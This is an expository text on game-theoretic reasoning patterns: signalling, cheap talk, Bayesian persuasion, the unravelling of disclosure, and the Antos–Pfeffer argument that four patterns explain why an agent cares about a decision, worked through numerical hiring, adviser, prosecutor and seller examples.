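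In Spence's own model, workers choose how much education to get. Employers compete for them and pay each what they expect that worker to produce. Some workers produce 1 and others 2, and an amount e of education costs the less productive e and the more productive e/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anybody with at least some standard amount e* and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the standard raises the wage by 1, so the less productive decline if e* is above 1, and the more productive accept if e*/2 is below 1. Any standard between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups and makes the employers' beliefs correct. Nothing in the model forces the standard down to the lowest level that separates them. At a standard of 1.9, education costs the more productive workers 0.95, although a standard just above 1 would separate the groups and cost them little more than 0.5.

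### Separating and pooling equilibria

In a separating equilibrium, A acts differently for each value of C, so B can work out C from the action. The equilibrium in which only the able buy the certificate is separating. In a pooling equilibrium, A acts the same way whatever C is, so B learns nothing from the action. The certificate game also has a pooling equilibrium, in which nobody buys a certificate and the employer would reject anyone who had one. It is like the equilibrium in the hiring game where nobody studies.

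We can't use Bayes' rule to decide whether it is reasonable for the employer to reject a certificate that nobody is expected to have, since x and y are both 0 and the formula divides 0 by 0. Subgame perfect equilibrium, which ruled out the empty threats in the taxi and piece-rate games, doesn't help either. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) note in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* that the tree for their hiring game has no proper subgames, meaning that no later part of it stands on its own as a game.

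But an applicant who isn't able would lose at least 1 by buying the certificate, however the employer responded, whereas an able applicant would gain 1 if it led to a job. An employer who unexpectedly saw a certificate should therefore conclude that its holder is able and make an offer, and an able applicant who foresaw this would buy one. Economists call this kind of argument the intuitive criterion. It eliminates the pooling equilibrium here, assuming the employer treats a surprising action as a deliberate choice rather than a mistake.

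The payoffs in Hammond and colleagues' hiring game lead to different results. A job raises the worker's payoff by 5, and going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The company gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. Hiring is therefore the company's best choice when the probability that the applicant is hard-working exceeds one third.

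These payoffs rule out full separation. If all the hard workers studied and got jobs, and the company rejected everyone without a degree, a lazy worker could get 5 − 2 = 3 by studying too. In their software listing, Hammond and colleagues make each temperament equally likely. One equilibrium is then for nobody to study and the company to hire everybody. In another, everybody studies because the company would assume an applicant without a degree was lazy. Studying then lowers every worker's payoff without helping the company distinguish hard workers from lazy ones.

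There is also an equilibrium between separating and pooling, in which half of the hard workers study and none of the lazy ones do. The company hires every graduate, since only hard workers study. Exactly one third of the applicants without a degree are hard-working, so the company is indifferent between hiring and rejecting them, and it hires 80% of them. A hard worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 by studying and 0.8 × 5 = 4 by not studying. A lazy worker also gets 4 by not studying, but only 3 by studying.

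If only 20% of workers are hard-working, the lazy ones have more to gain by imitating them, since the company would not hire anyone without some evidence. In one equilibrium, all the hard workers study and so do half of the lazy ones. The probability that a graduate is hard-working is then

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

which leaves the company indifferent. It hires 40% of graduates and nobody else. A lazy worker who studies gets 0.4 × 5 − 2 = 0, the same as by not studying, and a hard worker gets 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 1. If more lazy workers studied, a degree would become too weak as evidence for the company to hire anyone. If fewer did, the company would hire every graduate, and more lazy workers would want to study.

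All these equilibria fit one graph:

| Game | Who gets the degree or certificate | What it tells B | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, 40% able | The able | The holder is able | Hires holders only |
| Certificate, 40% able | Nobody | Nothing | Hires nobody |
| University, 50% hard-working | Nobody | Nothing | Hires everybody |
| University, 50% hard-working | Everybody | Nothing | Hires every graduate |
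| University, 50% hard-working | Half of the hard workers | The holder is hard-working | Hires graduates and 80% of others |
| University, 20% hard-working | The hard workers and half of the lazy | The holder is hard-working with probability 1/3 | Hires 40% of graduates |

Whether an agent benefits from imitating others depends on the costs and probabilities, which the graph leaves out. But even these don't determine the answer, since with fixed costs and probabilities the certificate game has two of these equilibria and the university game has three.

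Antos and Pfeffer mention a case in which the graph permits signalling but the numbers rule it out. If one action is best for A whatever C is, B should infer nothing about C from A's action.

### Messages that cost nothing

A certificate separates applicants because it is harder for some of them to earn than for others. Ordinary talk, which economists call cheap talk, takes the speaker no effort, whether it is true or false. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) studied how much cheap talk can still convey when the two agents' interests partly agree.

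Suppose an adviser (agent A) knows the right size for a project, a number t that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The adviser sends a message to a manager (agent B), who then chooses a size s. The manager wants s to equal t and loses (s − t)². The adviser wants s to exceed t by a bias b and loses (s − t − b)². Only the adviser knows t, but both agents know the rest of the setup.

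The graph has no arrow from the adviser's message to either payoff, so the message has no direct effect and doesn't manipulate anyone. Signalling is the adviser's only reason to prefer one message to another. The fact matters to the adviser because the adviser wants a larger size when t is higher.

With a bias of 0.1, the adviser cannot simply report t. If the manager believed every report, the adviser would report t + 0.1. The manager would then subtract 0.1, and the adviser would have a reason to add 0.2. But the adviser may still be able to report truthfully whether t is low or high.

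Let the boundary between low and high be c. On hearing "low", the manager thinks that t is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and c and does best to choose the midpoint, c/2. On hearing "high", the manager chooses (1 + c)/2. An adviser for whom t is exactly c must be indifferent between these two sizes. Otherwise, by the same preference, an adviser with t just on one side of the boundary would want to send the wrong message. Such an adviser wants a size of c + b, so this must lie halfway between the manager's two choices:

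c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = (1 + 2c)/4

Solving for c gives c = ½ − 2b, which is 0.3 when b is 0.1. The manager chooses 0.15 on hearing "low" and 0.65 on hearing "high". An adviser with t = 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. The adviser prefers 0.15 if t is lower and 0.65 if it is higher, and so does best by reporting correctly which side of 0.3 t is on.

The two intervals are unequal because the adviser prefers larger projects. When t is just below the boundary, the adviser will say "low" only if the manager's response to "high" would overshoot even what the adviser wants. "High" must therefore cover a wide range of numbers, which makes it less informative.

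The same reasoning applies to finer divisions. At every boundary, the size that the adviser wants must lie halfway between the midpoints of the two neighbouring intervals. If the boundaries are c₀ = 0, c₁, c₂ and so on up to 1, this gives

(cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ) = (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. N intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if these increases leave some length for the first interval, which requires 2N(N − 1)b < 1. For b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 with two intervals and 1.2 with three, so two is the most that the adviser can convey. A larger bias makes the intervals grow faster, and fewer of them fit:

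| Adviser's bias | Most intervals possible | Boundaries | Manager's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

With one interval, the adviser conveys nothing and the manager always chooses 0.5. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. It exists at any bias, because the adviser has no reason to send informative messages to a manager who ignores them, and the manager is right to ignore messages that aren't informative. With a bias of 0.1, the two-interval equilibrium is also possible, and both agents do better in it.

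The adviser's average loss is always the manager's plus b². At a bias of 0.1, the adviser loses about 0.093 on average when babbling and 0.041 with two messages. If the adviser could commit to reporting t exactly, the manager would choose t, and the adviser would lose only 0.01. The adviser's freedom to exaggerate therefore hurts both agents, much as the principal suffers from being free to lower the rate after the worker has made the effort. A document that the adviser could withhold but not falsify would change the problem, since the manager could believe whatever it showed.

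Babbling differs slightly from pooling, because the adviser may send many different messages as long as they don't depend on t. A message can also affect B's choice without informing B. Antos and Pfeffer describe a version of the card game in which B wins $30 for a correct guess. In one equilibrium, A always announces a high card and B always believes it. Each of the three values is equally likely, so B expects $10 from any guess and loses nothing by following A's announcement, while A gets the best possible payoff every time. This depends on B's indifference, because B would do better to guess medium if high cards were even slightly rarer than medium ones.

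### When one agent's gain is the other's loss

In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss. Antos and Pfeffer observe that a selfish, rational agent in such a game has no reason to signal anything of interest to the other, and that the other has no reason to believe such a signal.

For costless messages, this follows because B can guarantee its no-message payoff by ignoring what A says, and A can hold B to that payoff by always sending the same message. In equilibrium, B therefore gets exactly what it would get if A could not speak. Suppose A sees whether a coin landed heads or tails, sends a message, and pays B 1 if B guesses correctly. If one message made B more likely to guess heads, A would send it only when the coin showed tails. B would notice and guess tails instead. In the only stable outcome, B learns nothing, even though all four signalling paths are in the graph.

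A's action may reveal information to B even when it also affects the payoffs directly. For example, in a small poker game, A and B each stake 1. A sees a card that is equally likely to be good or bad, and can raise the stake to 2. If A doesn't raise, A wins 1 with a good card and loses 1 with a bad one. If A raises, B can fold and lose 1, or call and play for 2.

In equilibrium, A always raises with a good card and bluffs a third of the time with a bad one, so a raise increases the probability of a good card from 1/2 to 3/4. B then loses an average of 2 × ¾ − 2 × ¼ = 1 by calling, the same as by folding. B calls two-thirds of raises, which makes A indifferent about bluffing, because a bluff yields an average of ⅓ × 1 − ⅔ × 2 = −1, the same as not raising. A's average gain is 1/3.

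A's raise informs B, but A would be better off if it didn't. If B drew no conclusion from a raise, B would always call. A could then stop bluffing, win 2 with a good card and lose 1 with a bad one, for an average gain of 1/2. A raises because good cards are worth playing for higher stakes, even though raising gives B information about A's card. Bluffing limits how much B can infer.

Communication can fail even when the agents' interests are not opposed. The manager and an adviser with a bias of 0.25 would both gain from a truthful report, but the manager cannot rely on any message from this adviser.

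## Revealing and denying: changing what another agent can find out

An agent whose messages nobody would believe can sometimes let others check the facts for themselves. The house seller (agent A), for example, decides whether to admit a surveyor. The seller doesn't know whether the walls are damp but wants a sale either way. A buyer (agent B) reads the surveyor's report and then decides whether to buy at a fixed price. The buyer would gain 3 from a dry house and lose 5 from a damp one.

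If half of such houses are damp, a buyer without a survey expects ½ × 3 − ½ × 5 = −1 and doesn't buy. An accurate survey would lead to a sale whenever the house was dry, so the seller should let the surveyor in. If only a quarter of such houses are damp, a buyer without a survey expects ¾ × 3 − ¼ × 5 = 1 and buys. With a survey, the seller would lose the sale one time in four, so the seller should keep the surveyor out.

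Both choices are cases of revealing-denying, in which A controls how well B can learn a fact. Antos and Pfeffer explain that A's incentive to help or obstruct depends on whether B is more likely to do what A wants when B can infer the fact with confidence.

### The path through the report

Revealing-denying shares two paths with manipulation and signalling. One leads from A's decision to B's (here Admit → Report → Buy), and the other from B's decision to A's payoff (Buy → U_A). Antos and Pfeffer's test also requires an effective front-door path from A's decision to one of B's utility nodes. This path must contain converging arrows and be open given what B observes. In the seller's case it is Admit → Report ← Damp → U_B, where the arrows from A's decision and the hidden fact converge at the report.

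The path is open only because the buyer sees the report. Suppose the surveyor lists any damp that the inspection finds, and can find none from outside. Before the report arrives, the buyer would learn nothing about the walls from hearing that the seller had refused entry. Once the buyer has a report that lists no damp, it matters whether the surveyor went in, because the walls are dry if so and as likely to be damp as before if not. The report links the seller's decision to the damp just as the car's failure to start links the battery to the tank.

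B's information must therefore include the effects of A's action, which the signalling test leaves out. Leaving them out here would block every path of this kind, because the first node where the arrows converge always lies downstream of A's decision. Seeing an effect of that node instead, such as an insurer's quote that depended on the survey, would also open the path, though the buyer could infer less from the quote.

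If the buyer never saw the report or anything that depended on it, the seller would have no reason to care whether the surveyor came. The same would be true if the buyer planned to demolish the house, since there would then be no arrow from Damp to the buyer's payoff.

There is no arrow from Damp to Admit because the seller doesn't know whether the house is damp, so the buyer can't infer anything about damp from a refusal alone. In signalling, A knows the fact and has to care about it, but revealing-denying only requires A to care about what B does. A card player who always wants B to guess high can't inform B by talking, but could still do so by turning the card face up.

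### A prosecutor who chooses the investigation

The seller can only admit the surveyor or refuse, but some agents can choose how much an investigation will reveal. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor (agent A) who wants a judge (agent B) to convict. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and neither agent knows more than that. The prosecutor designs an investigation, for example by deciding which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. The judge sees both the design and the result.

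The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, and so convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor wants.) The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

As a MAID, the game has chance nodes Guilt and Result, decision nodes Investigation and Verdict, and a utility node for each agent. Its seven arrows are:

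- Guilt → Result and Investigation → Result: the evidence depends on the truth and on how the prosecutor looks for it.
- Investigation → Verdict and Result → Verdict: the judge knows both.
- Verdict → U_A: the prosecutor cares only about the verdict.
- Verdict → U_B and Guilt → U_B: the judge wants the verdict to fit the facts.

The revealing-denying path is Investigation → Result ← Guilt → U_B. No other pattern holds for the prosecutor's decision. The investigation affects both payoffs only through the verdict, which rules out direct effect and manipulation, and the prosecutor has no private information to signal.

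Without an investigation, the judge acquits everybody. A fully revealing investigation leads the judge to convict exactly the guilty, who are 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates the innocent with probability 3/7. *Bayesian Persuasion* has this as a pair of probability tables, while a textbook, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), pictures it as a convict bin and an acquit bin. Of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones go into the convict bin, along with 3/7 of the 70 innocent ones, which is another 30. Half the people in the bin are guilty, as Bayes' rule confirms:

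Pr(guilty | incriminating result) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The judge therefore convicts all 60, knowing that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

| Investigation | Chance of incriminating an innocent defendant | Probability of guilt after an incriminating result | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
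|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0% | 70% |
| Fully revealing | 0 | 1 | 30% | 100% |
| Best for the prosecutor | 3/7 | 0.5 | 60% | 70% |
| Slightly less accurate | 1/2 | 0.46 | 0% | 70% |

The guilty always get an incriminating result in the last three rows. Raising the innocent's chance of getting one from 3/7 to 1/2 lowers the probability of guilt given that result below 0.5, so the judge acquits everybody.

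No other design gets more than 60%. The judge's probability of guilt, averaged over the possible results, must equal the original 0.3. If the judge convicts a share c of defendants, and each of them is guilty with probability at least 0.5, then 0.5c can't exceed 0.3, so c can't exceed 0.6.

The investigation that is best for the prosecutor doesn't help the judge. The verdict is correct 70% of the time, which the judge could achieve by acquitting everybody. Whenever the judge convicts, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, because if the evidence were any stronger, the prosecutor could incriminate a few more innocent people and still have them convicted.

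Kamenica and Gentzkow solve the general problem by plotting A's expected payoff against B's belief. For the prosecutor, the payoff is 0 when the belief is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. They then draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. A curve is concave if a straight line between any two of its points never passes above it. For the prosecutor, this curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1. The curve's height at B's original belief is the highest expected payoff A can achieve. With an original belief of 0.3, that is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

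A can't gain by revealing anything where the curve is no higher than the plot. If 60% of defendants were guilty, for example, the judge would convict everyone without an investigation, and a fully revealing investigation would reduce convictions to 60%. The prosecutor would then want to deny the judge any evidence that might change the verdict. Whatever B initially believes, A does best to deny information if A's payoff is a concave function of B's belief, and to reveal everything if it is convex.

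### Why the prosecutor has to commit

The judge will convict after an incriminating result only if the prosecutor can't tamper with the process. The diagram rules out tampering because the judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose, and the prosecutor makes no further decision between the result and the verdict.

Suppose the judge sees the result but not the design, so the arrow Investigation → Verdict is missing. If an incriminating result made conviction more likely, the prosecutor would choose an investigation that always returned one. Such a result would leave the probability of guilt at 0.3, and the judge would acquit. The prosecutor therefore gets no convictions in any equilibrium.

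A prosecutor who learns the truth but is free to say anything about it does equally badly, because the judge ignores the prosecutor and always acquits, as Kamenica and Lin (2024) point out in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*. More generally, they find that, setting aside coincidental ties in the payoffs, A gains from commitment exactly when A's best investigation involves chance. The prosecutor's best investigation does, because it randomly incriminates some innocent people and clears others.

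To see why, suppose A's best investigation always gives the same result for the same facts. If there were facts for which A would rather have the response B gives to a different result, A could make the investigation give that other result in a small fraction of those cases. B would still respond to each result as before, so A would gain, and the original investigation couldn't have been the best. A is therefore willing to report every result truthfully and needs no commitment. The prosecutor is not willing to do this. When the defendant is innocent, the prosecutor would always rather report incriminating evidence, so the judge would not believe a mere promise to do so only three times in seven.

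Kamenica and Lin also estimate that, if B has two actions and there are many possible facts, A gains nothing from commitment in about a quarter of all possible combinations of payoffs.

Persuasion can work without perfect commitment. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank either issues its official report or, with some probability, releases whatever message the country's leader wants, and the firm that reads it can't tell which has happened. Suppose the prosecutor can likewise replace the result with an incriminating one in 20% of cases. The prosecutor can compensate by choosing a more accurate investigation, which incriminates the innocent with probability 2/7 instead of 3/7. The overall chance of an incriminating result for an innocent defendant is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/7 = 3/7, and the judge still convicts 60% of defendants. But if the prosecutor could replace the result in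 more than 3/7 of cases, incriminating results would be too unreliable for the judge to convict even if the investigation were perfect, and the conviction rate would drop abruptly from 60% to 0.

Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that many institutions provide enough commitment for their model to be a reasonable approximation. Since the Supreme Court's 1963 ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*, American prosecutors have had to disclose evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered its design before enrolling anyone. The model also assumes that the prosecutor controls what information comes to light. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that an unexpected witness could violate this assumption, because the prosecutor would have to disclose the witness's evidence too.

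### Finding out for oneself

A and B may be the same agent at two different times. In that case, as Antos and Pfeffer point out, the pattern describes exploration.

Suppose a commuter will make the same journey today and tomorrow. The usual road takes 30 minutes. A new road takes either 20 or 44 minutes, with equal probability, and takes the same time on both days. Trying it today takes 32 minutes on average, which is 2 more than the usual road. But if it takes 20 minutes, the commuter can use it again tomorrow and save another 10. On average, what the commuter learns today therefore saves 5 minutes tomorrow, and trying the new road saves 3 minutes overall.

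The path runs from today's choice of road to today's journey time, where it meets the arrow from the new road's speed, and then on to tomorrow's journey time. The direct effect of trying the new road is a loss of 2 minutes, and revealing is worth 5 minutes. If the commuter were making the journey only once, only the direct effect would matter. Exploration can also involve other people, as when a principal makes a moderate offer to find out what kind of worker will accept it.

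An agent who decides alone has no reason to deny itself free information, since it can always ignore what it learns. But a fully revealing investigation would halve the number of convictions the prosecutor wins, because the judge would learn as much from it as the prosecutor does.

### Evidence that an agent can withhold but not fake

Sometimes A already knows the fact and can choose whether to show B proof of it. The fact then has an arrow to A's decision as well as to what B sees, and B can learn both from the evidence and from A's choice to show or hide it. Revealing-denying and signalling can therefore both apply to the same decision. Sanford Grossman (1981) analysed agents who have to tell the truth but can leave things out, as did Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

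Suppose a seller knows the quality of a product, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The seller can show a certificate that proves the quality or stay silent, but can't forge a different certificate. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 3. Sellers whose products had a quality of 4 or 5 would do better by showing their certificates. Buyers would then know that a silent seller's product had a quality of 1, 2 or 3, and would pay only 2 for it. A seller with a quality of 3 would now show the certificate too, and the price after silence would fall to 1.5. A seller with a quality of 2 would then do the same, and buyers would take silence as proof of a quality of 1. By this argument, which economists call unravelling, buyers learn the quality of every product even though no seller has to reveal anything.

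The same argument applies to the biased adviser whose messages the manager couldn't trust. Suppose the adviser has a document that proves the right size t for the project. The adviser always wants a project larger than t, so the manager can treat silence as evidence that t is as low as possible. The adviser then does best to show the document, and the manager chooses t. With a bias of 0.25, the manager's average loss falls from 0.083 to 0 and the adviser's from about 0.146 to 0.0625.

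Unravelling also means that the prosecutor needs less commitment than the original example assumes. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the outcome is the same if the prosecutor sees the result privately and can hide it but not falsify it, provided the judge knows which investigation took place. A judge who saw no result would assume that it had cleared the defendant. But the prosecutor still needs to have limited the investigation beforehand. A prosecutor who knew whether each defendant was guilty, and could only prove it or stay silent, would get convictions only for the 30% who were guilty.

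For unravelling to go all the way, B has to be sure that A has the evidence. Suppose half of the sellers have no certificate and can't prove that they lack one. There is then an equilibrium in which sellers with certificates show them if the quality is 3 or more and hide them if it is 1 or 2. Silent sellers are a mixture of those without certificates, whose average quality is 3, and those hiding a quality of 1 or 2, whose average is 1.5. Buyers therefore pay

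(0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5) / 0.7 ≈ 2.57

after silence. This is more than a seller with a quality of 2 could get by disclosing and less than a seller with a quality of 3 could get. Sellers with nothing to show lose 0.43 on average because buyers suspect them of hiding something.

Even a small fee for showing the certificate can stop the process early. When the silent sellers have quality 1 or 2, the one with quality 2 gains only 0.5 by proving it, so a fee above 0.5 would keep that seller silent.

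Unravelling also needs someone to gain at each step by revealing more. If only a quarter of houses are damp and the price is fixed, buyers will buy without a survey. A seller who knows that the house is dry then gains nothing by proving it, so sellers of damp houses can stay silent too without arousing suspicion. Some agents also want B to underestimate the fact. If a customer proves that a product is worth 5 to them, the only shop selling it may then charge them 5.

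### Announcing one's own future moves

A can also reveal something it will do later. Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, study a game in which two players take turns choosing between two moves. Before the game begins, one player can announce some of its future moves. It can choose which moves to announce, but has to keep to whatever it announces. This player corresponds to agent A, although Artemov and Prud'homme call it player B.

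The other player, agent B, does not reliably know whether A is rational, so B judges each move by its guaranteed payoff, the least B could receive after making it. A knows that B reasons this way. To avoid ties, Artemov and Prud'homme assume that no two outcomes give a player the same payoff.

In the smallest example, B moves left or right, and A then chooses between two outcomes. Moving left will give B either 0 or 2, and moving right will give B either 1 or 3. B moves right because the worst payoff there is 1 rather than 0. A then chooses the outcome that gives B 3 and A 2.

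Now suppose A announces that, if B moves left, A will choose the outcome that gives B 2. This raises B's guaranteed payoff from moving left to 2, so B moves left, and A gets 3 instead of 2. B receives 2 instead of 3, even though B's guaranteed payoff has risen from 1 to 2.

A's announcement is true, and it works because A leaves out what it would do on the right. If A had announced that too, B would have compared 2 with 3 and moved right. The announcement's effect also depends on B's cautious rule. A player who knew A's payoffs and expected A to act on them would already predict 2 on the left and 3 on the right, so it would learn nothing from the announcement and would move right.

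The announcement has to rule out the worst outcome for B. If A prefers the outcome on the left that gives B 0, announcing that choice would leave B's guaranteed payoff from moving left at 0, and B would still move right. Artemov and Prud'homme conclude that A can't bring about either outcome on the left in this case. This is true if A can announce only what it would do anyway. But the definition they use in their main theorem lets A commit to any move, so A could commit to the outcome that gives B 2, and B would move left. Whether A would want this depends on its own payoff from that outcome.

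The theorem concerns games in which each player moves n times. Artemov and Prud'homme call a path possible if, once A has announced its own moves along it, each of B's steps on it has a strictly higher guaranteed payoff than the alternative. They prove that A can bring about any possible path with at most n announcements. If each player moves ten times, the game has 4 to the power 10, or 1,048,576, outcomes, but A can reach any outcome that announcements could produce by announcing at most ten moves.

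The proof is short because the definition already requires B to prefer every step of the path, and n is the number of moves A makes along it. The theorem doesn't imply that A can reach many of the outcomes. In another example from the paper, each player moves twice, and the 16 outcomes give B payoffs of 0 to 15 from left to right. Possible paths end only at the outcomes worth 10, 11, 14 and 15 to B. B won't start by moving left, where it can get at most 7, because moving right guarantees at least 10. A could reach all four without announcing anything, since B moves right on both its turns anyway and A's moves determine which of the four results.

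A also has to work out which path to announce. The number of candidate paths grows exponentially with the length of the game, and Artemov and Prud'homme leave the search for an efficient method to future work.

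## Why four patterns are enough, and under what assumption

Nothing so far rules out a fifth pattern. Pfeffer and Gal proved that there isn't one, provided agents ignore information that makes no difference to them. They called strategies of this kind well-distinguishing, or WD, and established three things about them:

- If all agents play WD strategies, every motivated decision takes part in at least one of the four patterns.
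- If one of the patterns holds for a decision, there are some payoffs and probabilities for which the agent cares about that decision.
- WD strategies always include a Nash equilibrium.

A small example shows why the first result needs an assumption. Two equally good candidates apply for a job. One, agent A, can wear a blue tie or a red one to the interview. The employer, agent B, doesn't mind which candidate gets the job, and decides to hire A if the tie is blue. The employer loses nothing by this rule, and A does best to wear blue, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. A now cares about the tie's colour, but the colour doesn't affect A directly, doesn't change what either candidate is worth to the employer, and isn't evidence of anything. A's decision is therefore motivated without fitting any of the four patterns.

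The WD assumption excludes the employer's rule, which treats blue and red ties differently even though the color doesn't matter to the employer. Antos and Pfeffer restate the result in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* without this assumption, saying that a choice outside the four patterns has no effect on the agent's utility, but the tie is a counterexample to that version.

### What makes a difference

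In *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games*, Antos and Pfeffer explain that the restriction bars an agent from varying its decision rule with information that has no effect on its own utility. Two natural definitions of "no effect" rule out too much.

If an agent could distinguish two pieces of information only when it would lose something by treating them alike, the small poker game would have no equilibrium. Without this requirement, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which A always raises with a good card and sometimes bluffs with a bad one. The requirement rules it out because A could treat the two cards alike by always raising, and would lose nothing as long as B's strategy stayed the same.

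Alternatively, one might compare A's expected utilities in equilibrium, and forbid A to distinguish q from q′ whenever

EU(A | q, d, σ_−A) = EU(A | q′, d, σ_−A) for every action d

This is also too strict. Suppose A and B choose heads or tails at the same time, and both know whether it is a weekday. A gets 1 if their choices differ. B gets 1 if they match, or 2 if they match on heads at a weekend. In equilibrium, B chooses heads half the time every day, so A always expects ½ from either choice. By the formula, the day therefore makes no difference to A. But A has to choose heads half the time on weekdays and a third of the time at weekends, since otherwise B would have a reason to favour one side.

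The diagram offers a better test. In *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (2008, written in 2002), Milch and Koller call a set of a decision's parents ignorable if the agent has a best decision rule that doesn't use them, whatever the payoffs, the probabilities and the other agents' strategies. They prove that a set X of parents of agent A's decision D is ignorable exactly when D and its other parents d-separate X from A's utility nodes downstream of D.

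The day is relevant under this test because the path Day → B's choice → U_A is open. B might use the day, and A might then need to know it. The tie is not relevant, because once the employer's decision is fixed, no open path connects the tie to the employer's payoff.

One round of the test may not be enough. In the card game where A always wants B to guess high, A can ignore the card. B can't ignore A's message at first, because it might depend on the card. Once A ignores the card, B can ignore the message too. On this reading, a WD strategy uses only the information that remains after the test is repeated until nothing more can be ignored.

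The restriction is milder than it may sound, since WD strategies can use a fact that matters only because other agents act on it. For example, a traffic light does not directly change either driver's payoff, but a driver who expects the other to go on green has a good reason to look at it.

### The argument by cases

If A's decision D is motivated, then for some information that A might have, switching actions changes A's expected utility. A's action can affect only nodes downstream of D, so a directed path must lead from D to one of A's utility nodes. If such a path contains no other decision, the pattern is direct effect.

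If every such path runs through another decision, let D′ be the first decision after D on a path that transmits the change, and let B be the agent who makes it. (B can be A at a later time, like the commuter who tries a new road.) A decision-free path leads from D to D′, and a directed path leads from D′ to A's payoff. Manipulation, signalling and revealing-denying share these two paths. B must also respond to what it observes of A's action, because otherwise the change would stop at D′.

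B plays a WD strategy, so B responds only if the observation matters to B's own payoff. Some path that is open given B's information, and that doesn't pass through D′, must therefore connect A's action to one of B's utility nodes. Any path out of D starts either with the arrow or against it, which leaves three possibilities:

- The path follows the arrows all the way from D to B's payoff. A's action changes what B's options are worth, and the pattern is manipulation.
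- The path starts against an arrow, from D to something that influenced A's action, and reaches B's payoff from there. A's action is evidence of a fact C that matters to B, as in signalling.
- The path starts with an arrow and later turns against one. The arrows converge where it first turns, as they do at the surveyor's report, and the pattern is revealing-denying.

In signalling, A's action can be evidence of C only if A acts differently depending on C. Since A also plays a WD strategy, C must affect A's payoff along some path that doesn't go through D, which is the fourth path in the definition of signalling. The proof therefore uses the assumption twice, to limit what B responds to and what A's action reveals to the things that matter to each of them.

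A full proof would also have to apply the same reasoning to each further decision on these paths, without becoming circular, because the patterns require those decisions to be effective too.

### Numbers that make an agent care

Proving the second result requires payoffs and probabilities that give the agent a reason to care which action it takes. These are easy to find in the smallest diagram for each pattern. For direct effect, A gets 1 for one action and 0 for the other. For manipulation, B gets 1 for matching A's action and A gets 1 if B goes left, so A goes left to get B to do the same.

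In a simple signalling game, only A sees the result of a coin toss. A then sends B a message, and both agents receive 1 if B guesses the result correctly. In a simple revealing-denying game, the coin is tossed in a dark room where neither agent can see it, and A decides whether to switch on a light for B. With the same payoffs, A gets 1 by switching on the light and an average of ½ by leaving it off. Such examples are harder to construct for larger diagrams, because the paths can share nodes.

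Even with these numbers, A may not care in some equilibria. The signalling game still has a babbling equilibrium, in which what A says makes no difference.

### Why a WD equilibrium exists

Antos and Pfeffer credit Pfeffer and Gal with proving that every game has an equilibrium that satisfies the assumption about strategies. The assumption would be of little use if some games had none. Milch and Koller's results suggest one way to see why such an equilibrium always exists.

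Deleting the arrows from ignorable information into a decision gives a smaller game. In an equilibrium of that game, no agent would gain from having the deleted information back, because it already has a best decision rule that doesn't use it. The equilibrium is therefore also an equilibrium of the original game. Since there are finitely many arrows, one can repeat this until no arrow into a decision is ignorable. The game that remains has a Nash equilibrium in which no agent uses ignorable information.

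Milch and Koller prove this for games with sufficient recall, meaning that no agent's own decisions strategically rely on each other in a cycle. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done meets this condition. A forgetful agent may need to match its choice today to a random choice it made yesterday, and separate decision rules for the two days can't always achieve that. A game with such an agent may have no equilibrium in decision rules, with or without the WD restriction.

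### A certificate that costs everybody the same

An employer's response to a certificate that costs everybody the same is harder to dismiss than a response to a tie, because the certificate can carry information, while the tie has nothing to do with the job.

If the certificate costs every applicant 1 in the certificate game where 40% of applicants are able, and the other payoffs stay the same, full separation is impossible. But suppose able applicants always buy the certificate, the others buy it with probability 2/3, and the employer hires half of those who have it and nobody else.

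The probability that a certificate-holder is able is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5

The employer therefore expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 from hiring a certificate holder, the same as from rejecting one, and is willing to hire half of them. None of the applicants without a certificate are able, so the employer is right to reject them. An applicant expects 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0 from buying the certificate, the same as from not buying it. This is true whether or not the applicant is able, so both groups are willing to behave as described.

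The strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The certificate is informative, since the probability that an applicant is able is 0.4 overall, 0.5 with a certificate and 0 without one. Eighty per cent of applicants buy the certificate and 40% get a job. But an applicant gains nothing by taking their own ability into account. Able applicants could buy the certificate less often, or the others more often, without being worse off.

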